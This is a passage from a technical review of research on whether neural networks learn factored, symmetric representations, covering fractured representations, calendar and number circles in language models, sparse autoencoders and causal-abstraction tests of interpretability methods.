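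The failure on upright 5s is consistent with these theorems, which assume full augmentation. If the training data include 5s at only seven of the eight angles, rotating the dataset changes it, so the data do not meet that condition. We can also infer little from the theorems about what any one network has learned, because averaging over the starting weights makes the ensemble equivariant even before training. Someone who examines a single network may find no part of it that represents the symmetry.

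### What the infinite-width theory leaves out

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their architecture does not already contain. The main objection is that their theory assumes a fixed kernel, or measure of similarity between inputs. This holds for infinitely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. Networks of ordinary width do change their kernel, often within the first few epochs, and may learn new features that bring rotated copies of a digit closer together.

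Networks trained on group composition do learn such features. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition eventually answered correctly on pairs left out of its training data, so gradient descent can extend a cyclic symmetry to new cases.

In the addition task, the missing pairs were scattered at random, so every number appeared in many training pairs. This made the task easier than the digit experiment, which withheld every image of one digit at one angle. The addition network also had to use the group to produce its answers, whereas a digit classifier can reach high accuracy on its training data without representing the angle.

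Perin and Deny accept that networks that learn features might succeed where their theory predicts failure, perhaps with other starting weights, datasets or architectures. They mention a 2025 result by Jacot, Choi and Wen that deep networks can learn symmetries when they learn features. In that work, however, a symmetry means that the answer depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, so changes in all other directions have no effect. Rotation has a different kind of structure, because it moves a digit a long way through the space of images and eventually brings it back.

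The experiments on finite networks show that the failure occurs in three common architectures trained on small images of digits. They are weaker evidence about large models trained on varied data, because an object missing from one angle in that data may resemble thousands of others that do appear from that angle.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network that gives the right answer for every input can still represent a symmetry badly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. The representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if changing one property also changes others that should be independent of it. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*, in which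 each regularity appears once and independent properties stay separate.

Their main example is a picture of a skull that is almost symmetric from left to right. A small network draws it one pixel at a time. It receives a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Since the inputs depend only on the pixel's position, the researchers could also draw the output of every hidden neuron as a picture.

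The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 images at a time, and visitors chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, without having to aim for a particular image. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered the weights of the underlying networks and occasionally added neurons and connections.

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network to reproduce the skull. They first rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image. The resulting image looked the same as the original.

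In the evolved network, the hidden neurons' patterns were left-right symmetric from the early layers onward, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular and often had fine detail unrelated to the skull, and their left and right sides did not match until the output layer.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink, and most changes kept the two sides alike. In the trained network, changing weights distorted the picture and usually broke the symmetry. Networks that drew a butterfly gave similar results. In the evolved network that drew an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side without affecting the rest. In the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem,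 and the stem's colour changed with the background.

### Why a symmetric picture can have lopsided parts

A function with one input shows how this can happen. The absolute value |x| is symmetric, and a network can build it from two ReLU neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

One neuron handles positive values of x and the other handles negative values. The output is symmetric only because both neurons have the same output weight. If the first neuron's weight rises to 1.2, the function becomes steeper on the right than on the left. With a neuron that computes x², the output stays symmetric whatever the weight. The evolved networks could use neurons of this kind, such as one that computes a bell curve with the same value at x and −x. Every later neuron that depends only on such neurons is symmetric too.

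However, the two ReLU neurons are not a failure under the group-theoretic definition of Higgins and colleagues, because reflection swaps their activations, which makes the layer equivariant. The sum of the activations is |x|, which reflection leaves unchanged, and their difference is x, which changes sign. These correspond to the two irreducible representations of the mirror group. A network can therefore represent the symmetry exactly while being fractured in the sense of Kumar and colleagues, and an inspector would find the symmetry by looking at sums and differences of neurons instead of single neurons.

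Kumar and colleagues considered a similar objection, that the trained network might look orderly in a different basis, meaning other combinations of its neurons. To check, they first used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. Drawn as pictures, these directions looked slightly better organized than single neurons but far less orderly than the evolved network. They then varied the weights of a randomly chosen layer in random directions. The evolved network's skull still changed in recognizable ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained network's skull became distorted.

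The principal components are the stronger evidence. If reflection only swapped pairs of neurons, each component over a symmetric grid of pixels would be either symmetric or antisymmetric, meaning that reflection reverses its sign, unless several components had equal variance. For example, the analysis recovers |x| and x from the two ReLU neurons. The disorder that remained in the components suggests that the trained network did more than divide the picture into mirrored halves.

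The random directions cannot settle the question. In the ReLU example, almost any random direction has a component along the difference between the neurons, so it breaks the symmetry even though the layer is equivariant. A random direction would also change both position and hue in a perfectly disentangled code. A more direct test would fit a matrix that maps the activations at some pixels to those at their mirror images, then measure how well the matrix works on other pixels.

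### Objections and replies

The comparison may be unfair to gradient descent because the whole task is a single picture. The network trains on every pixel it will ever have to draw, so it gains nothing from using one half to predict the other. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture stands for everything a model can do, and each pixel for an individual question. This answers the objection that a skull is just one output, but it doesn't give the network a reason to generalize. The researchers suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it begins to share structure between them or stays fractured as the loss falls.

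The lack of variation matters even more for the claim about entanglement. The skull's mouth always has the same width and its eyes never close, so the data don't show that mouth and eyes are separate properties. The hidden processes in Shai and colleagues' experiments did vary independently, which provided that kind of signal. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that examples of moving mouths could help, but they find it interesting that the evolved network separated these features without such examples.

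The evolved network also had an advantage, because the target was its own picture. Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but people had selected this one's ancestors over many generations and may have preferred pictures with simple structure, including symmetry. Even if this makes the comparison unfair as a contest between training methods, it still shows that the same architecture can produce the same picture with a much more orderly interior, and that one cannot tell from a low loss which interior a network has. Networks with only ReLU neurons, a more typical choice for gradient training, were also disorderly.

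Kumar and colleagues say they selected which weight changes to show, trying to present both networks at their best while remaining representative of most of the changes. They published the complete set so that others could check whether they had picked only the most striking ones. The comparison still depends largely on visual judgement, and a score for symmetry across all the weights would make it more convincing.

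The evidence from language models is weaker because most of it concerns outputs. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time instead of nine. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it used different mechanisms to add different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues also report that GPT-4o could replace numbers but not words at given places in a list, and could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's.

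These errors resemble the failure on upright 5s, where a network does not apply a transformation to a class that lacked examples of it. Kernel regression theory explains such failures by similarity alone, without separate mechanisms for each class. Inconsistent outputs are therefore poor evidence that a network's internal representation is fractured. According to Kumar and colleagues, consistent outputs are not evidence against fracture either, since the network trained to draw the skull produced a perfect image. Testing the hypothesis on language models therefore requires examining their internal computations.

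### Does the order of learning matter?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discoveries explains much of the difference between the two skull networks. In the evolved network's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything resembled a skull. Later changes built on this structure. Gradient descent trained the other network directly on the finished picture, with a loss that did not reward finding symmetry first.

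They compare this to language models, which encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs simple sums for calculus before it has learned general arithmetic might develop a separate shortcut for them. It would later have to merge the shortcut with general arithmetic, which could be harder than learning a single method from the start.

Gradient descent sometimes learns the relevant structure early. It did so in the group networks of Marchetti and colleagues and the transformers of Shai and colleagues, probably because learning that structure reduced the loss fastest. Learning a mirror symmetry in one picture has no such advantage if copying each side separately reduces the error just as quickly.

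Whether training has a fixed target may also matter more than which algorithm it uses. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, although NEAT had produced both. This suggests that replacing gradient descent with evolution would not be enough to prevent fracture.

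In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a deep network can fit its data in many ways, and that training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first. Once the predictions are good enough, training does little to replace the patchwork with one general structure. Unification can still occur, but only under particular conditions. On this view, the skull and the factored transformers are consistent with each other because the conditions of training differed.

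Other recent work tries to produce unified networks deliberately. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds an autoencoder-based training loss meant to encourage the kind of structure found in Picbreeder networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links this structure to less forgetting when a network learns something new. It also argues that unified solutions are rare among the networks that can solve a given problem, so training is unlikely to find one by chance. Success is hard to measure because, as *Are UFOs Real?* points out, the loss cannot distinguish a well-organized network from a disorderly one, and researchers have few networks whose internal structure they already know to be good.

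## What factor structure has been found in large trained models?

Nobody has a complete list of the causes behind ordinary photographs and text. Researchers studying models trained on them therefore choose variables that people recognize, such as an object's colour or the day of the week, and test whether a model encodes them separately. In image models these variables are hidden causes, most of which have no obvious symmetry group. In language models the best-studied variables are cyclic, so most of the evidence from these models concerns irreducible components.

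### Concepts in image models

No collection of photographs covers every combination of objects, colours and places. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what an image model's internal representation must look like if classifiers trained on some combinations are to work on all of them. They set three requirements:

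- *Divisibility*: for every combination of concepts, the representation space has a region where the classifiers give exactly that combination.
- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations label all the others correctly.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every picture.

The main theorem covers concepts with two values each and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. If all three requirements hold, the internal representation z must be a sum with one vector for each concept,

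z = u₁(c₁) + … + uₖ(cₖ),

where c₁ to cₖ are the values of the concepts. Changing one concept must also move z at right angles to the change produced by any other. The group-theoretic definition of disentanglement implies the same kind of sum for position and hue, but it doesn't require right angles.

Suppose a picture shows a cat or a dog, on a sofa or a beach, and a model encodes the four combinations as follows.

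| | Sofa | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Dog | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |

Each vector is the sum of an animal part, (±2, 0), and a place part, (0, ±1). Gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Whichever three pictures we train on, the boundary between cats and dogs is the vertical line through zero, so the fourth picture is on the correct side.

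If we move both beach vectors three units to the right, to (5, −1) and (1, −1), each vector is still the sum of a place part and an animal part, but the two parts are no longer at right angles. A classifier trained without the dog on the beach still puts its boundary at zero, so it labels that dog a cat. If we instead move only the dog on the beach, to (−4, −1), the four vectors are no longer such sums. The boundary then tilts for some training sets and not for others, which violates stability.

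Uselis and colleagues tested how closely real models match this structure. They used the CLIP and SigLIP families, which are trained on images with captions, and the DINO family, which is trained on images alone. They tested these models on three image collections with known concepts. For each concept value, they averaged the representations of all images with that value, then measured how well sums of these averages reproduced the individual representations.

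The sums explained only part of the variance, about 40% to 60%, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions belonging to different concepts were closer to right angles than in an untrained network. Their average cosine similarity was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network, where zero means a right angle.

The team also trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. In all three collections, models whose representations were closer to sums classified the unseen combinations more accurately. This doesn't establish that the additive structure causes the higher accuracy, since better training could improve both.

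The variance measure is also lenient, because it ignores every direction the classifiers do not use. The lookup table for the 15 states of position and hue would get a perfect score if its classifiers added up the units for each value, even though most of the table's variance is in components that mix position and hue.

The theorem derives a model's structure from the assumption that the model already generalizes, so it does not show that training will produce such a model. Uselis and colleagues note that networks trained from scratch may not meet the conditions, though sums and right angles did emerge in their synthetic experiments, especially with many concepts. The theory also assumes that the image model is fixed and only the classifiers are retrained, and it requires every permitted training set to yield identical probabilities, which real models are unlikely to achieve.

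### Circles for days and months

In language models, the best-known structures are the circles that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that need more than one dimension, meaning that no rotation splits them into two independent parts or into two parts that never occur together. They started from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions into clusters, reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

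To test whether models use these circles, the team asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The team then moved the point on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of that token's activations with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. The angle on the circle therefore carries most of the information the model uses about the starting day.

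A model can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as it would get by guessing.

The circles may come from the text itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the number of months between them. In a table of these frequencies, adjusted for how common each word is, each row is therefore nearly the same as the one above it, shifted by one place. The table's main directions of variation are Fourier waves. They proved that simple word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur together, must then arrange the months in a loop. They found the predicted shapes in these models and in large language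 models.

The loop remained even when the team removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words varies with the season, and their links to the months are enough to restore the pattern. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also obtained cyclic structures from correlations between words, using networks trained only to compress lists of the words in a text.

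This explanation predicts irreducible components but not product factors. The twelve months form the group Z₁₂, which splits into Z₃ × Z₄. A pure Z₄ component would treat January, May and September as the same, but little in ordinary text groups those months together. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the strongest wave is the slowest, which completes one cycle per year. That wave is a mixed component because it changes under shifts in both Z₃ and Z₄.

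### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for different numbers showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also changed roughly in a straight line as the numbers grew. The researchers combined these patterns, together with a wave of period 100, into a generalized helix:

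h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a fitted matrix that places the nine terms in the model's activation space.

The intervention gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. Its effect was measured by how much it raised the score of the right answer.

| Task | Actual activations | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
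|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The three fitted methods have the same number of dimensions. On addition problems, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual activations. On multiplication problems it recovers 66%, which is less than the directions of greatest variance recover, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure that the helix doesn't capture.

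Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add two numbers, a and b, by rotating the helix, as in the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems, and replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of the performance. But they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models.

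### Why August plus six makes fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary addition, and then converting 14 to February. A model that places the months on a circle might instead be expected to move halfway around it.

The team searched for small subspaces that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. To check each subspace, they replaced its contents with those from another question and tested whether the model's answer changed as predicted. Just before the neurons of layer 18, they could change each input independently with more than 95% success. The answer was present just after those neurons, but the team could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25.

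Copying activations between tasks gave the clearest evidence. When the team copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a month question into an addition problem produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, the copied activations contained the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many errors arose when the model converted the sum to a month.

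Switching off 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate clusters for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which write to directions at right angles to one another.

Llama therefore separates irreducible components of decimal notation, not of the calendar. The last digit of a number follows the group Z₁₀, which splits into Z₂ × Z₅. The waves with periods 2 and 5 each depend on only one of these factors, while the wave with period 10 depends on both. Llama uses all three waves in its calculation, but not the twelve-month wave.

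These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day early in the calculation. Their experiment showed that related models read the day from the circle, but not how they move from one day to another.

### Periodic signals that a probe cannot read

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, extended the search for periodic patterns in number representations to much larger models, including GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. In all of them, the vectors for numbers had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks appeared in word embeddings that predate large language models, and even in a count of how often each number appears in text.

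The team proved that a linear probe can read the last digit only if there is a period-10 peak, but that even an arbitrarily strong peak does not guarantee that it can. Suppose a number with last digit r and remaining digits m has the code Ar + Bm. The size of the peak depends only on A. If B is small, numbers with the same last digit lie close together, but if B is large, they are scattered among numbers with other last digits, and a linear probe can do little better than guess.

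This failure occurred in a trained LSTM. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer with 300 million parameters. It stayed at chance on an LSTM of the same size trained on the same text, although the LSTM had a stronger period-10 signal. The failure also occurred in a transformer trained on text in which every number had been replaced with a random one, with the overall frequencies unchanged. This transformer still had the peaks, but the probes fell to chance.

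Models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters generally passed the probe test, with nearly perfect results for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. This is the evidence from the largest models, but it concerns only how they encode numbers, and the tests did not intervene on their answers.

### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of a commercial model is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

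The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder and found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. They also averaged the activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Removing these dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. When the researchers replaced the average for the current count with the average for another, the model changed its decision about whether the word "aluminum" would fit.

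Counts don't form a cyclic group, since a line has a beginning and an end, but the model handles a shift in the count much like a rotation. Some attention heads turn the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Such a head responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

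Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The remaining errors come partly from this simplified boundary and partly from the model's predictions of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model handles words made of several tokens.

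### Weekdays and hours

If a model represented the day and hour together as a position on a single circle covering the whole week, late Monday would be close to early Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had seen hints of this in Mistral 7B, where adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's representation towards that of a neighbouring day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that combined seven days with 22 clock times.

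The codes for clock time and weekday were largely separate. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. Within the plane, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The model also used the two codes separately. When the researchers moved the activations up to halfway towards the next or previous day, the model's predicted hour for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along the part of the early–late direction outside the weekday ring changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Day and hour are therefore disentangled to a good approximation, more so than the language and topic timers that Zhang and Marin-Llobet studied. *Decomposing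 Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also reports separate subspaces for a language model's current token, its position, the previous token and the topic.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) examined whether the points between days on the weekday circle mean anything. When they moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along a smooth curve through the seven days, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in order. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, as ordinary steering does, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days.

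Gupta and colleagues found that the smooth change occurs only close to the output. When they moved the activations in layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Sentences expressing doubt about which of two days was meant did not fill the gap either. These sentences moved the activations towards the centre of the circle while keeping them roughly in line with one of the two days. Seven separate points are enough to represent the group Z₇, so the model can represent the symmetry despite these gaps, but a smooth curve fitted through its activations can pass through regions that it never uses.

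### Where researchers have looked

Most of these findings concern variables whose structure people knew in advance. Calendars are cyclic, decimal digits repeat, and the image collections came with lists of their concepts. These successes are therefore weak evidence about how often large models separate the factors of tasks nobody has analysed.

Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features by how strongly each seemed to need several dimensions. The circles for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, came 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers do not know why they found so few other interpretable examples. Such features may be rare, they may need more than two dimensions, or people may not recognize what they represent.

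Knowing the task does not always reveal which quantities a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first studied line breaking with only probes and interventions, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They consider their geometric method straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to apply to more complex concepts. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* adds that standard measures of disentanglement assume the true factors are known, which is not the case for natural data, and that some concepts are too closely linked for any model to separate them fully.

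A wider search can reduce the bias. Feucht and colleagues tested every period from 1 to 150 on ordinary addition, not only those that suit a calendar, and then checked whether the waves they found affected the answers to the calendar questions. Negative results need similar care, because a search based on the wrong group can miss existing factors, as happened with multiplication modulo a prime.

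## Can interpretability tools recover the factors without being told them?

Unlike the researchers who studied calendars and numbers, an overseer inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't know in advance which variables it uses, so the tools have to find them. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the model's activations. Most evidence about SAEs concerns features that people recognize in text, which are closer to hidden causes than to product factors or irreducible components.

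### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Each entry of f is called a *latent*, and the matching column of D is its direction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

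‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second penalizes every active latent, so most latents stay at zero. The directions have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

This design assumes that each concept is a single direction and that only a few concepts are present at once. Zhou and Klindt's theorem on sparse recovery also requires few active causes. Position and hue fit neither assumption, because each needs a plane rather than a single direction, and every picture has both. Individual values such as "red" fit better, since each hue appears in only a third of the pictures.

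### What an SAE and a probe make of the 15 states

Suppose we train an SAE on the disentangled two-plane code, in which position and hue each have their own circle of radius 1. A dictionary of eight directions, one for each position and each hue, reconstructs every picture with two latents at strength 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary of 15 directions, one for each combination, needs only one latent at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. This is the lowest penalty possible for exact reconstruction, because each picture's vector has length √2, and directions of length 1 whose strengths add up to s cannot produce a vector longer than s. If the SAE has enough latents, the penalty therefore favours a lookup table even when the code is cleanly factored. Leask and colleagues describe the same problem with three colours and three shapes, where a small dictionary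 has six latents and a larger one has nine, including one for "blue square".

On the one-circle code, where the angle is θ = 72p + 120h degrees, neither an SAE nor a linear probe isolates the hue. The best 15-latent dictionary again has one latent for each state, and the probe fails because all three hues have the same average. But if we write the point as a complex number z with angle θ and raise it to the fifth power, its angle becomes

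5θ = 360p + 600h, which is the same angle as 240h.

Raising z to the fifth power removes position and puts the three hues at the corners of a triangle, where a linear probe can identify them perfectly. Cubing z isolates position in the same way. Giving the probe products of up to four coordinates would not help it identify hue, because z, z², z³ and z⁴ all average to zero over each hue's five points.

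The model itself could easily use the hue. Neighbouring states are 24 degrees apart, and the cosine of 24 degrees is about 0.91, so a neuron that computes

ReLU(cos(θ − θⱼ) − 0.92)

responds only to state j. Fifteen such neurons, added in groups of five, name the hue. One more layer is thus enough to use information that a linear probe misses completely.

### Does a second dictionary contain the same features?

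If a model has one true list of features, two SAEs trained on it should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched the latents of one SAE to those of the other twice, once by their rows in W and once by their columns in D, each time making the average cosine similarity between partners as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

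By this test, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were still interpretable, so any single SAE probably misses features that a person would recognize.

The overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries, rose with longer training, and was higher for SAEs trained with a penalty on active latents than for TopK ones. Earlier studies found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries without TopK. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the loss. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest a less worrying cause. If a concept occupies a curve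 or surface, many sets of directions cover it equally well, so two SAEs can have no directions in common and still describe the same shape.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAE latents are *canonical*, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size, and adding such latents tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction. Others overlapped with latents already in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several of them.

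To test whether latents could be broken down, the team trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time. The breakdown was far from complete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but it shows that a latent with a clear label can be a compound, like "blue square".

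Other latents break the assumption of sparsity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which some researchers had regarded as training errors. When they removed the subspace of these dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, very few dense latents appeared. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model. Dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions, because a latent's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to cover both directions along a line.

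Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or the first letter of the next word. The meaning of others seems to change with the text. One pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge whether the new text matched examples of the latent's activity. The judgements were unclear 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same document, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other documents. A fixed label for such a direction would mislead an inspector. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they warn that an SAE may find the right subspace but the wrong axes within it.

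### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Explaining a network requires both finding its features and showing how it computes with them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual standards lead to a single explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Their evidence concerns the intermediate steps of an algorithm, which need not be factors in any of the three senses. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is addition modulo 2. The network was small enough for them to try every possible *circuit*, a subset of its neurons and connections.

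They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 536 ways that agreed with the activations, for a total of more than 45,000 readings. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could carry the algorithms' intermediate results. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether, and every one passed a test that swapped intermediate results between inputs.

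As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one, because several were equally simple. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A richer task may therefore allow fewer interpretations, although the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

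Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. This standard is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but it doesn't help determine whether the model uses a particular variable, because explanations that fit equally well can differ on that point.

### When the map can be anything

The swapping test comes from *causal abstraction*, a framework for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for hue. Researchers run the network on two pictures, replace the part of the first picture's activations that should hold hue with the same part of the second picture's, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps for which it does is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A variable may be spread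 over many neurons, so before swapping, researchers train an invertible map that gathers it into a few coordinates. They undo the map after the swap.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still produce every output, and the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables. For example, in any code that gives each of the 15 states its own point, a map can rename the points as pairs (p, h), swap the hues and convert back. Another map can do the same for the rows and columns of any other five-by-three table of the pictures, so the test would also confirm variables that nobody would call factors.

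In experiments, such maps worked even on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the receiver. With a flexible map, accuracy on the swapping test reached 100% even for language models with random weights. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

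A tool has to be nonlinear to find the hue in the one-circle code, but a tool that allows every nonlinear map will find hue in any lossless code. One way to limit the map is to test it on values it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. The fifth power would pass such a test, because a readout fitted to some combinations of position and hue also works for the others, while an arbitrary renaming fitted to some points can't be used to predict the rest.

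### Restricting the map

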